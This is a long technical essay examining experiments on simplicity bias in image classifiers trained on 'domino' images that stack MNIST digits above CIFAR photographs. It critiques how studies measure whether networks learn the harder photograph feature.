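A network can still recover the digit after changes of this size by checking which pixels are above 0.5. Ink starts close to 1 and the background at 0, so after the attack the ink is still above about 0.7 and the background is at most 0.3.

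Photographs have no such gap. If the values in some patch of a photograph span no more than 0.6, an attacker can turn the whole patch a uniform grey by moving each value by at most 0.3. This could probably erase much of the detail that separates a small car from a small truck. Because the limit is ℓ∞, the attacker can change values in both halves by up to 0.3 at once.

Under these conditions, even a training method with no preference for simple features would probably learn to rely on the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the networks' failure to reach the best possible robust accuracy to extreme simplicity bias, but the networks were already at 98% to 99%. The attacker can largely erase the photograph, so it isn't clear that using it could add the last one or two percentage points.

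Tao and colleagues call the 0.30 budget "improper" and replaced it with one that lets the attacker change the digit half without limit but forbids any change to the photograph. Their accuracies with randomized digits were:

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial, 0.30 on both halves | Adversarial, digit half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.1% | 51.6% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 88.6% |
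| DenseNet-121 | 48.8% | 49.2% | 90.8% |

The networks in the last column had learned to use the photographs. Their accuracy on ordinary domino images was almost the same, between 89.7% and 91.5%, so the digit no longer helped them much. These figures come from a single run of each experiment.

The reasoning behind the new budget comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training images to spoil what a network learns. Tao and colleagues treat domino images as CIFAR photographs to which an attacker has added an easy clue. They prove that training against every change within a budget limits the network's error on the untampered images, as long as the budget is large enough to undo the tampering. Erasing a white pen stroke requires changing its pixels by almost 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a budget of 0.30.

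Tao and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can eliminate simplicity bias, but that is true here only because the researchers chose which half the attack would destroy. If the attack can rewrite the digit at will, the network can learn only from the photograph. The result is a useful control, much like GoogLeNet's 95.4% on photographs alone. But it is no better evidence than the 0.30 experiment of which half a network prefers when both are intact, because in both cases the attack budget largely determines which half remains useful.

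A better test would use a perturbation budget at which neither half is enough alone but the two together are. Shah and colleagues tried this on synthetic data, where they could calculate the range of suitable budgets. Training collapsed to chance (50% accuracy), so the experiment couldn't show which features the network would have used.

### Small changes to the digit, large changes to the photograph

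Replacing a car with a truck changes the image far more than the usual perturbations do. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated photographs typically lie about 20 apart in ℓ2 distance, whereas Tao and colleagues limit their attacks on CIFAR-10 to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. Yet a network trained on matching domino images usually keeps its answer when someone swaps the photograph, and changes it after a small, well-chosen alteration to the digit.

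Kirichenko and colleagues found 0% worst-group accuracy when the digit predicted every training label. So in at least one of the two groups where the digit and photograph conflicted, the network never predicted the photograph's class.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports a less absolute result from a similar test. It trained networks on collages of MNIST and CIFAR images in which both parts predicted the label, then randomized the class of one part at test time. A standard network relied mostly on the digit. Changing the activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its input, shifted the balance between the two parts but did not completely remove the imbalance. In Shah and colleagues' checks on synthetic data, by contrast, the choice of activation function had made no difference.

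Small perturbations measure how steeply the logit changes near a given image, while swapping photographs compares two images that are far apart. If the photograph contributed one constant to the logit for all cars and another for all trucks, small changes to it would do nothing, but swapping a car for a truck would shift the logit. If its contribution instead varied sharply with fine texture that cars and trucks share, a tiny perturbation could matter even though swapping vehicles had no consistent effect.

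Searching for perturbations only in the CIFAR half would test complete reliance on the digit more directly than the unrestricted search that Shah and colleagues ran. If a network relies completely on the digit, no change to the photograph, however large, can alter its answer. In the five-to-one network, the answer flips once the attacker pushes *c* from 1 to below −5. No real photograph in that example has such a value, but an artificial pattern might, and one such pattern would refute complete reliance for that network.

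## Can the CIFAR class be read from the hidden layers?

To test whether a network's hidden layers still distinguish cars from trucks, researchers train a second classifier, called a decoder, on the hidden features and measure how often it gets the CIFAR class right. Randomizing half of the image or slightly perturbing it shows only how the network's output changes.

### How decoding works

A network's features are the inputs to its last layer, which computes the logit as a weighted sum of them. To decode the features, a researcher freezes the earlier layers and replaces the last layer with a new one fitted to labelled images. The new layer is usually fitted by logistic regression, which chooses the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible.

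On matching images the digit predicts the CIFAR class perfectly, so a decoder could score 100% from the digit features alone. The researcher therefore needs images whose digits carry no information about the class, either because all four combinations of digit and photograph are equally common or because the digits are random. On those images, only features of the photograph can help the decoder.

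Suppose a network has two features, *d* for the digit and *c* for the photograph, and its last layer gives them weights of 5 and 0, so it relies completely on the digit. A decoder fitted to predict the CIFAR class on balanced images would give *d* a weight of about 0 and *c* a large weight, and it would classify every image correctly. Decoded accuracy therefore measures how well some last layer could predict the CIFAR class from the features, regardless of how the network's own last layer uses them.

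### Digits above three kinds of picture

Kirichenko and colleagues placed the digits 0 and 1 above MNIST 7s and 9s, Fashion-MNIST coats and dresses, or CIFAR cars and trucks. The lower picture always determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images, depending on the dataset. They held back 20% of the training data to fit decoders. Both this held-back set and the test set had equal numbers of the four combinations of digit and lower picture.

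They trained a ResNet-20, a fairly small convolutional network, from random weights on each dataset for 500 epochs. They then measured its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images with a black square in place of the digit. For decoded accuracy, they fitted a logistic regression to the output of the last convolutional layer and again took the accuracy on the worst of the four groups. They also trained and tested a network on images without digits to get a rough idea of the best accuracy to expect.

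At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was 0% for all three kinds of picture, even the 7s and 9s, which are not hard to tell apart. These networks trained for 500 epochs, so the early stopping in Shah and colleagues' experiment probably doesn't explain why the photographs don't change the answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues got a different result when they looked at the features. At 99% and 95% correlation, decoded accuracy came close to that of the networks trained without digits for all three kinds of picture. Even at 100% it was high for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes. They concluded that networks still represent the complex half "even in these most challenging cases". But their own control experiment gives little support to this conclusion for cars and trucks at 100% correlation, the setting of the original finding.

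### What a black top half can and cannot show

Blanking the digit looks like the simplest way to find out what a network knows about the photograph. It worked well on Waterbirds, another dataset that Kirichenko and colleagues studied, in which birds appear on land or water backgrounds. A network trained with every landbird on land and every waterbird on water had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94.6% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network clearly could recognize the birds, although the backgrounds often misled it. (It had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which already contain a lot of information about birds.)

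On domino images the test is harder to interpret, because a network can read an empty square as a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat a square with no white pixels as a 1. A network that identifies a 1 by ink in the middle might instead treat the empty square as a 0. Either way, the empty square biases the network towards the same class on every blanked image.

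In the imaginary network with the logit 5*d* + *c*, this push can hide the photograph's contribution entirely. If the blank square gives *d* = 0, the logit is just *c*, and the network classifies every photograph correctly. If it gives *d* = −0.4, the logit is −1 for trucks and −3 for automobiles. The network then classifies every image as an automobile, so average accuracy is 50% and worst-group accuracy is 0%, although the photograph contributes as much to the logit as before.

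A high score on blanked images is therefore good evidence that the network can use the photograph, but a low score is weak evidence that it can't. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the blanking test on several domino datasets and treats a higher score as a sign of less reliance on the top half. Accuracy stayed above 98% when the top half was harder to learn than the bottom, and fell to about 50% when the top half was easier. A network would score about 50% if it gave all the blanked images the same answer, which it could do whether or not it had information about the bottom half.

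In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with SGD on digits above cars and trucks at 95% correlation. Worst-group accuracy was 1.7% on blanked images, but the decoder reached 71.0% on the same networks. From the blanking result alone, one could easily conclude that the network had learned nothing about vehicles.

The AUC would make blanking much more useful. All the blanked images have the same top half, so a constant shift in the logit doesn't affect the ranking, and differences between digits don't add noise to it as they do when the digits are random. In the example above, trucks score −1 and automobiles −3, which gives an AUC of 1 despite the accuracy of 50%. A network that relies completely on the digit would give every blanked image the same logit. However, the network wasn't trained on images with an empty square, so it may behave differently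 on them than on ordinary images.

### A network that never saw a photograph

Decoding avoids the problem with blank squares but has a different one. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters to the whole image, so a filter that detects the vertical stroke of a 1 also responds to the vertical edge of a truck. Even a network that learned only digits will therefore produce somewhat different features for cars and trucks.

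To measure this effect, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the digits alone, then fitted a decoder to its features for complete domino images. The table compares this network with one trained on domino images at 100% correlation.

| Lower half | Decoded accuracy, trained on digits only | Decoded accuracy, trained on domino images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 or 9 | 92.5% | about 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, coat or dress | 92.1% | comparable |
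| CIFAR, car or truck | 61.4% | comparable |

The 7s and 9s give the best evidence that a network learns from a half it appears to ignore. Training on domino images cut the decoder's error rate from about 7.5% to about 1%, so the 7s and 9s must have shaped the features in some way, even though the network misclassified a whole group of conflicting images.

The claim that information survives is also well supported for the clothing images, since a decoder can recover the class more than 90% of the time. But decoding worked equally well on a network that had never seen clothing images, so the result gives no reason to think that training on domino images put the information there.

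For cars and trucks, both claims are weak. An accuracy of around 61% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing and is far below the 95.4% that GoogLeNet reached on photographs alone (though that is a different network, and an average accuracy instead of a worst-group one). The domino-trained network also did no better than a network trained without photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same distinction in their appendix, where they conclude that the networks learn a good representation of the lower half when the correlation is *below* 100%, but their introduction is less careful about this limit.

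Comparable decoding accuracies do not mean that the two networks contain the same information. The domino-trained network might have learned a little about vehicles and lost some of the general-purpose features that help the digit-trained one.

The good decoding results at 99% and 95% also seem to depend on the training setup. Vasudeva and colleagues repeated the measurements for cars and trucks with larger networks, a starting step size ten times smaller and a much weaker penalty on large weights. With SGD, decoded accuracy at 99% correlation was 60.4% for ResNet-18 and 47.6% for ResNet-34, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 percentage points across five runs. Kirichenko and colleagues got 61.4% from a network that had only seen digits, which is close to the ResNet-18 result and well above the ResNet-34 result.

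### Why an untrained network is also needed

The digit-only control shows whether including the photographs in training added anything that a decoder can use, but not how much the decoder could have recovered before training.

Random filters already respond differently to different pictures, so a decoder given enough features can often find a combination that separates the classes. Even a linear classifier on raw pixels usually beats chance on CIFAR images.

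The meaning of the 61.4% depends on how well a decoder does on the untrained ResNet-20. If it scored 55% there, learning digits would have produced filters that also help with vehicles. If it scored 61%, training would have made no measurable difference. If it scored 70%, training on digits would have destroyed information about the photographs, as one would expect if networks lose the random features they start with. The 61.4% alone therefore can't show whether the photograph was "never learned" or learned and lost.

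A fair baseline needs the same architecture, layer and number of features as the trained network, because decoders generally recover more when they have more features. An experiment by Yunis shows how much this can matter. He concatenated the middle-layer features of five multilayer perceptrons and fitted a linear decoder to the result. He had trained the networks in successive rounds, preventing each new network from using the weight directions that earlier ones had relied on most.

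| Networks | Car or truck, decoded accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five from early rounds, which follow the digit | 65.1% ± 0.5 |
| Five from late rounds, which use the photograph more | 69.3% ± 3.9 |

Yunis warns that both numbers are probably too high, because the decoder is almost as large as the original network and can learn a lot by itself. He takes the difference between them as a sign that the later networks extract more from the photographs. That fits his swapping test, but the 4.2-point difference is about as large as the spread among the later networks, so it isn't strong evidence on its own.

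His pictures of the first layer's weights show more about the early networks. In a multilayer perceptron every pixel has its own weights, so one can look at the two halves separately. In the first round, the two strongest directions detected digits and had little signal in the CIFAR half. The decoder's 65.1% presumably comes from the many weaker directions, some of which may be little more than the network's random initial weights.

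Pretraining raises a similar problem. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a network that had been trained on ImageNet but not on this dataset, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. When they trained the network on Waterbirds before refitting the last layer, the accuracy rose to 92.9%. Someone who saw only the 92.9% might credit most of it to the Waterbirds training.

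### Where the photograph drops out

*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that separates how much information about the photograph the last layer fails to use from how much the earlier layers never extract. The experiment pairs each of the ten digits with one CIFAR class, so chance accuracy is 10% instead of 50%.

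Addepalli and colleagues gave the digit and the photograph to two separate ResNet-18 networks, instead of stacking them into one image as is usual. Each network produced 512 features, and a single last layer received all 1,024. This made it easy to neutralize either picture at test time. To see what the network could do with the photograph alone, they replaced the 512 digit features of every image with the average digit features over all of MNIST. They averaged features, not pixels, so no blurred digit ever enters the network.

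They then trained different parts of the network on different data. "Shuffled" in the table means that they paired the digits with the photographs at random, so only the photographs predicted the label.

| Layers trained | Digits in training | Accuracy with average digit features |
|---|---|---|
| All | matching | 51.9% |
| New last layer only | matching | 52.7% |
| New last layer only | shuffled | 65.1% |
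| All | shuffled | 88.5% |

The two middle rows use the same features, taken from the network trained on matching images. Refitting the last layer on matching images changes almost nothing, so the original weights were not an accident of that run. Refitting it on shuffled digits adds about 12 points, so the features contain information that the normal last layer doesn't use. A network trained with uninformative digits from the start scores another 23 points higher than this refitted version. That gap comes from the feature layers, which evidently learn less about the photographs when each one comes with an easy digit.

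A further check showed that the shuffled-digit decoder used only the photographs. Its accuracy was 65.1% on ordinary test images, whose digits match the photographs, and stayed at 65.1% when the researchers replaced the digit features with their average. It fell to 10.2% when they replaced the photograph features with their average instead.

The first row is surprising because the network scored 52% with the digit features averaged out, while a network that relied completely on the digit would have scored 10%. The network's last layer therefore gives the photograph considerable weight. Replacing the photograph's features with their average lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 97.4%, so the photograph also had some influence on the answers, at least when its features were replaced with unusual ones.

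This is consistent with the chance-level accuracies on randomized domino images. The five-to-one network would also classify every photograph correctly if its digit feature were set to zero, yet its prediction matches the digit whenever the two halves conflict. The experiment shows that a network trained on perfectly predictive digits can still give some weight to the photograph.

The design probably helps preserve information about the photograph, though. The photograph and the digit have separate networks, so the photograph's 512 features always reach the last layer and cannot encode the digit instead. In a stacked domino image, the same filters process both halves. Having ten classes to learn may also keep the training error high for longer. I would not expect the 52% to carry over to an ordinary DenseNet121 trained on two classes.

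Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the last layer prefers simple cues because the network stores them many times over and complex ones only a few times. On a coloured version of MNIST, where colour was the simple cue and the shape of the digit the complex one, 26 of a small network's 32 features tracked colour closely and only 4 tracked shape.

Repeating a feature gives it more influence in the largest-margin solution. Suppose the last layer receives *k* copies of a digit feature and one copy of an equally good photograph feature. The largest-margin solution weights all *k* + 1 inputs equally, so the digit has *k* times as much total influence as the photograph. With five copies, this gives the five-to-one network, in which the photograph has some weight but the digit determines the output whenever the two conflict.

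To counteract this, they refitted the last layer, still using only matching training images, with a penalty for features that can't be reconstructed from the logits. Accuracy with average digit features rose from 51.9% to 59.1%, and to 68.1% after they also adjusted the feature layers, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 99.8% or higher. Evidently, several last layers can fit the training data equally well while using the photograph to different degrees.

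The 65.1% accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing, but some of it might come from random filters. The experiment can't show how much, because none of the 18 training regimes in the comparison fits a last layer to an untrained network.

### Encoders trained without labels

*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* trains a ResNet-18 encoder without labels on images that stack a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. It uses two standard methods, VICReg and SimCLR. Both make two randomly altered versions of each image and train the encoder to give them similar features, while preventing all images from getting the same features. To decode the labels, the paper then trains a linear classifier on the frozen features.

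The outcome depends on the images used to train this classifier:

| Method | Trained on matching images, tested with random digits | Trained and tested with random digits | Trained with random digits, tested with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 51.6% | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| SimCLR | 51.6% | 62.6% | 51.8% |

The classifiers in the first column could rely on the digit, so their near-chance scores are almost no evidence about the encoder. Those in the second column could use only the photograph, and they scored above chance with the same encoders. Their scores fell to about 50% when the photographs became uninformative (last column), which confirms that they no longer followed the digit. With an encoder trained on the photographs alone, the score was 72.6%.

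So the encoders keep some information about the photographs, but it may not be specific to cars and trucks. In a further test, the paper replaced the vehicles with birds and cats, which the encoder had never seen. A classifier on the standard encoder scored 62.7%, compared with 62.8% for cars and trucks. Both results seem to come from general features such as edges and colours.

Another method, which trained the features of the whole image to agree with those of the digit alone and of the photograph alone, gave a different pattern. The digit and the photograph have only their class in common, so this amounts to teaching the encoder the labels. Decoded accuracy was 74.9% for vehicles and 58.6% for birds and cats, as one would expect if the encoder had learned something specific about vehicles.

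The decoded accuracies for cars and trucks at 100% correlation are similar across very different networks. They are around 61% for Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-20, 63% to 64% for the self-supervised encoders and 65% for Yunis's early perceptrons. A network trained only on digits scored 61.4%, so accuracies in this range may reflect little more than what any reasonable set of image features would give.

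Decoding accuracy for the CIFAR class can fall below these figures, however. In the self-supervised study, training the encoder's features for the whole image to agree with those of the digit alone reduced accuracy to 52.7% with VICReg and 58.8% with SimCLR. Training that rewards only information about the digit can evidently remove much of the information about the CIFAR image.

### Decodable and used are different properties

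The 7s and 9s show that a class can be decodable without affecting the answer. The decoder recovered the class 99% of the time, but the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Vasudeva and colleagues found something similar for cars and trucks at 99% correlation when they trained a ResNet-18 with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Decoded accuracy was 71.4%, while worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was 0.2%.

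Decoding also can't detect smaller effects of the photograph on the score, because it replaces the last-layer weights that determine them. Two networks can have the same decoded accuracy even if one gives the photograph's features a weight of 0 in its last layer, and so relies completely on the digit, while the other gives them a weight of 0.1. Telling them apart requires comparing their original logits on pairs of images with the same digit but different photographs.

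A network can use the photograph without its class being decodable, for example by responding only to brightness. A linear decoder can also miss class information that is present in the middle layers. Suppose two units have the same sign for trucks and opposite signs for cars. No weighted sum of the two separates the classes, but a later layer can separate them perfectly by combining the units nonlinearly.

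The gap is narrower at the last hidden layer. If a network consistently gives trucks higher logits than cars when the digit is the same, its last-layer weights separate the classes a little, and a new decoder trained on that layer with enough data should do at least slightly better than chance. Decoding at chance there would therefore be good evidence against any consistent use of the vehicle class, though not against an effect of brightness. The results for cars and trucks at 100% correlation are above chance, so they do not settle whether the original last layer uses the difference.

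## What changes when the digit no longer settles the label

In the original domino images the digit predicts every label, so a network can fit the training data without learning anything about the photographs. A natural control is to make the digit less predictive of the label and leave the photographs unchanged. If the same kind of network then learns the photographs, it could have learned them beside a digit all along, and it didn't because the digit was sufficient. GoogLeNet's 95.4% on photographs alone can't establish this, since a network might learn photographs well in isolation and still fail to learn them when an easier signal is present.

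Researchers have weakened the digit by giving it several meanings and by making it sometimes wrong.

### One digit, two classes of photograph

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) pairs each digit with two CIFAR classes. A 1 appears with an automobile or a cat, and a 2 appears with a dog or a truck. The label is the photograph's class, so there are four labels, each with 5,000 training images. A 1 narrows the label to "automobile" or "cat", and only the photograph distinguishes the two.

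Du adds the digit as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, whereas domino images stack it on the photograph. The first filters of a convolutional network therefore already mix the digit with the photograph. Du trained a ResNet-18 with SGD for 150 epochs.

The test set has 1,000 images of each of the eight combinations of digit and class, four of which never occur in training. The network labeled 99.73% of the images with a 1 "automobile" or "cat", all but about 11 of 4,000. It labeled 99% of the images that paired a 1 with a dog "cat".

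Du infers a decision tree from these answers, in which the digit selects two classes and the photograph decides between them. The tree describes the answers well, but it doesn't show that the network processes the digit first. A network that adds up evidence from both halves would behave the same way. If a 1 adds 10 points to both "automobile" and "cat", and a photograph of a dog adds 3 points to "dog" and 2 to "cat", then "cat" has the highest score.

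One of Du's two scores, prediction consistency, is accuracy over all eight combinations. A network that follows the tree perfectly gets 50%, because the digit excludes the right answer in half of the test images. Du's network got 49.35%.

The average hierarchical classification accuracy measures how consistently the photograph determines which of the digit's two allowed classes the network picks. It is the share of images assigned to the class chosen more often, rescaled so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 100. The network scored 93.65, which corresponds to a share of 96.8%. The score doesn't depend on whether the choice is correct, so a network that consistently called dogs automobiles would also score well, but Du reports separately that 96.83% of the answers were right about whether the photograph showed a vehicle or an animal.

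So the network did learn from the photographs beside a digit, but it only had to learn to tell vehicles from animals, because each digit's pair contains one of each. It never had to tell an automobile from a truck, since those appear with different digits.

Du then used the method of Kirichenko and colleagues to refit the last layer on images whose digits carried no information about the label. The last column below follows from the other two.

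| Network | Right class | Right about vehicle or animal | Right class, among those right about vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 49.24% | 96.83% | 50.9% |
| Last layer refitted | 68.12% | 97.55% | 69.8% |
| Trained on photographs only | 87.75% | 98.30% | 89.3% |

After refitting, the network is within a point of the photograph-only network at telling vehicles from animals, but almost 20 points worse at telling automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs. The hidden layers learned much less about the distinctions the digit provided than about the one it did not, even though they saw the same photographs in the same training run. This is the most direct evidence that the network's neglect of the photograph depends on the digit being enough to determine the label. Some of the gap may instead reflect difficulty, since automobiles and trucks are harder to tell apart even without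 a digit.

Du got a similar pattern from a fully connected network with ten hidden layers. Another experiment added a third level, in which a white patch in one corner narrowed eight classes to four, a digit narrowed them to two, and the photograph decided between those two. The network does not favor digits in particular. When Du paired each patch with two digits and let the digits determine the label, the network used the digits only to choose between the two paired with that patch.

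### The reverse case

Du also swapped the roles, making the digit the label. Automobiles are paired with a 1 or a 2, and cats with a 7 or a 9. The photograph could narrow the label to two digits, but the digit image alone determines the label. Accuracy over all combinations was 99.24%, and the hierarchical score was 0.93.

A network that ignores the photograph should score near 0. It always answers within the photograph's pair when the combination is familiar and never does when it isn't, so it averages 50%, which rescales to 0. Du concludes that the networks "largely ignore" the complex features.

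"Largely" is the right word. If Du computes the hierarchical score separately for each combination, the reading that reproduces the 96.83% above, the two scores imply that the network misclassified at most 0.3% of the images with familiar combinations and 1.2% to 1.5% of those with unfamiliar ones. Swapping the photograph therefore changed the answer for about one image in a hundred. The shared filters may be the cause, since an unfamiliar photograph could disturb the reading of the digit, and the effect may not carry over to stacked images. It is still a small departure from complete reliance, measured by the answer rather than the score.

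### A digit that is right 95% of the time

The alternative is to keep two classes and let the digit contradict the photograph in a few training images, with the photograph always giving the label. When the two halves conflict, an observer who weighs both should follow the photograph only if the chance of having read it correctly exceeds the digit-label correlation. At 95% correlation, the observer must be more than 95% sure from the photograph that the vehicle is, say, a truck, and at 100% no certainty is enough. Low worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network ignores the photograph.

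The correlation also controls how hard training pushes the network to learn the photograph, as Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, work out. Suppose a network has learned a digit that agrees with the label with probability λ, and nothing else. Ideally it gives the digit's label a probability of λ. Each image's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability of the wrong label, which is 1 − λ for a matching image and λ for a conflicting one. Matching images make up a share λ of the data and conflicting ones 1 − λ, so each kind contributes λ(1 − λ), and the total push towards the photograph is 2λ(1 − λ). With an uninformative digit it would be ½. The ratio is

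4λ(1 − λ),

which is 0.19 at 95% correlation, 0.04 at 99% and 0 at 100%.

On this account, a network stops learning about the photograph when the digit always predicts the label, and learns about it more slowly when the digit almost always does. In practice a network never becomes completely certain, so it keeps learning a little even when the digit is perfect. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a part of the network that is still free to learn the photograph. Under similar conditions, with synthetic yes-or-no features and a constant supply of new examples, Qiu and colleagues found that a small network eventually learned the complex feature perfectly even when the simple feature matched the label 99% of the time.

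Domino datasets are limited in size, and results on them vary a lot. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam at 95% correlation. They trained two ResNets from random weights for up to 500 epochs, with a starting step size of 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam, and averaged five runs. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Network | Optimizer | Ordinary images | Digit blanked | Decoded |
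|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1.7 ± 1.8 | 71.0 ± 0.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 14.2 ± 3.2 | 20.6 ± 5.8 | 84.7 ± 0.2 |
| ResNet-34 | SGD | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 59.3 ± 3.9 |
| ResNet-34 | Adam | 9.6 ± 4.2 | 18.3 ± 5.3 | 82.7 ± 1.0 |

Adam raised accuracy on ordinary images by a factor of 17 for the smaller network and 40 for the larger one. But the Adam-trained ResNet-18 got about 86% of its worst group wrong, so its answers still depended mostly on the digit. The change is clearer in the decoded accuracies, which were 83% to 85%, far above the 61.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from a network trained only on digits. At 99% correlation, Adam no longer improved either network's answers, as one would expect if the threshold for following the photograph is so much higher.

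Adam's advantage may come from dividing each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. At 95% correlation, weights that respond to the photograph get small gradients, and Adam amplifies their updates.

The comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer, though, because SGD and Adam used different step sizes, and each was tried at only one. SGD did much better in the training setup of Kirichenko and colleagues, so two ways of using SGD may differ as much as SGD and Adam do.

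SGD does not always favour the misleading feature either. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on digits with an added pixel that also predicted the label. SGD gave better accuracy on the digits than Muon while the pixel was faint, but Muon overtook SGD as the pixel became brighter. The paper attributes this to SGD concentrating on whichever feature is dominant.

The choice of top half also matters. Qiu and colleagues put digits 0 and 1, digits 7 and 9, or pictures of dresses and coats above cars and trucks, at 95% correlation. They found that harder top halves interfered less with learning the vehicles. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet were much less affected by the top half at every level of difficulty.

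When training includes a few conflicting images, ordinary networks range from almost never following the photograph on such images to following it fairly often. A digit that doesn't perfectly predict the label makes it possible for a network to learn the photograph but doesn't guarantee it. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* also reports that the bias persisted in the ten-class version after the correlation in the training set was broken.

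### A noisy simple feature that still wins

Shah and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment with what looks like the same structure, and their networks didn't learn the complex features at all.

Each example consists of 50 numbers. One is a simple feature, usually positive for one class and negative for the other. For 10% of the examples, this number is drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of class. A cut at zero classifies half of these examples correctly, so the simple feature alone allows 95% accuracy. The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the noisy and clean shares, but the main text and the 95% figure show that 10% is meant to be the noisy share. The other 49 numbers are 7-slab features, in which the two classes occupy alternating bands, and each of them predicts the label perfectly.

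Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers and 100 to 300 units per layer, trained on 40,000 examples, reached only 94.0% to 94.9% test accuracy. This was after choosing the best of 180 combinations of step size, batch size, momentum and weight penalty for each network by validation accuracy. Randomizing the simple feature lowered test accuracy to 49.7% to 49.8%. The same networks reached about 100% when the data did not contain the simple feature.

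This is stronger evidence of neglect than chance accuracy on randomized digits. The simple feature is close to zero in the noisy examples, so even a small contribution from the slabs would decide the answer. If the five-to-one network had slabs in place of the photograph, it would classify all of these examples correctly and reach 100% on the ordinary test set. With the simple feature randomized, it would get 55%, because it would still classify the noisy tenth correctly. The results rule out such a network.

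### Why photographs get through and slabs don't

In both experiments, a simple feature predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and a complex feature always does. ResNets trained on domino images with SGD behave somewhat like the synthetic networks, with worst-group accuracies below 1%. Those trained with Adam clearly use the photograph, as did the SGD-trained network of Kirichenko and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments could explain these varying results.

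A conflicting domino image has a clear digit that points to the wrong class, whereas Shah and colleagues' noisy examples are ambiguous. A network that has learned the simple feature as well as possible gives each class probability ½ on the ambiguous examples, so each one pushes it towards the complex feature with strength ½. These examples make up a tenth of the data, so their total push is 0.05, compared with 0.095 for conflicting and matching domino images together at 95% correlation. The push is therefore about half as strong in Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, which would slow learning of the complex feature but hardly explains why none took place.

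Another test by Shah and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They raised the share of noisy examples to 50%, for a total push of 0.25. Test accuracy stayed at 75%, the most the simple feature allows, and combining up to ten networks did not help because they all made the same mistakes. However, the test deliberately used a small training set, so the networks may have lacked the data to learn the slabs.

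Memorization is a more promising explanation. The synthetic networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% on their training data, so they fitted most of the roughly 2,000 examples for which the simple feature predicts the wrong label. If they had done so by learning the slabs, test accuracy would have risen too. Once a network has memorized its exceptions, training puts almost no pressure on it to learn the complex feature. Qiu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their networks learned the complex feature when a constant supply of new examples made memorization impossible, but often failed to when the training set was fixed and the correlation was high.

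Yet memorization can't be the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues left out stronger weight penalties because these kept both training and test accuracy at 95%, even after 10 million updates. Those networks had neither memorized the noise nor learned the slabs, though a strong penalty might also make the slabs harder to learn. A domino dataset is also easier to memorize, since one with 10,000 images at 95% correlation would have only about 500 conflicting images.

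The type of network probably matters less. Du's fully connected network learned to use photographs beside a digit, so convolution isn't necessary. But in Du's training set, the digit only narrows each image's label to two classes, which gives a push of ½, ten times that of the noisy examples. The result leaves open whether fully connected networks would learn a complex feature beside a simple one under a weak push.

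The remaining explanation, the difficulty of the complex feature, seems the most likely. A single cut through a 7-slab feature does little better than chance, so a network gains almost nothing until it has found several of the bands. Photographs contain partial cues, such as colours and edges, that each improve the predictions a little, so a network can build on them even when the training signal is weak. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) supports the general link, reporting that on synthetic data, networks of a fixed size relied more on a misleading feature as the correct decision boundary became more complicated, and that larger networks relied on it less.

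The difficulty of the slabs can't be the whole explanation, since the networks learned them perfectly when nothing simpler was available. It has to combine with the weak push, and perhaps with memorization. Giving the noisy synthetic examples a clearly wrong simple feature instead of an ambiguous one would help separate these causes, as would replacing the seven slabs with three.

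## What theory says about why the digit wins

Researchers need data simple enough to calculate with to prove which feature a network learns, so they replace each half of a domino image with a few numbers. Shah and colleagues built such data alongside the images and proved that a small network trained on it learns only the simple feature. Their proof covers a very short stretch of training, and later papers cover what happens after that.

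### Numbers in place of pictures

In the synthetic data, a linear coordinate stands in for the digit. It lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates the classes. A *k*-slab coordinate stands in for the photograph. Its *k* bands alternate between the classes, so separating them takes *k* − 1 cuts. By default, each example has one linear coordinate and 49 slab coordinates, and any one of the 50 is enough to predict the label perfectly.

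Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random before training. This spreads each coordinate over all the inputs, so a network can't find the linear feature by picking out a single input. Adding more slabs didn't make the networks use them. With 249 slab coordinates and one linear one, a network with 2,000 hidden units kept an AUC of 1.0 when they randomized all the slabs, but its AUC fell to 0.5 when they randomized the linear coordinate.

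For the proof they simplified the data further. In the linear-slab-noise data, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, ε is a random sign, and an example has *d* coordinates:

- *x*₁ = *y* (the linear coordinate)
- *x*₂ = ((*y* + 1)/2) · ε (the slab coordinate)
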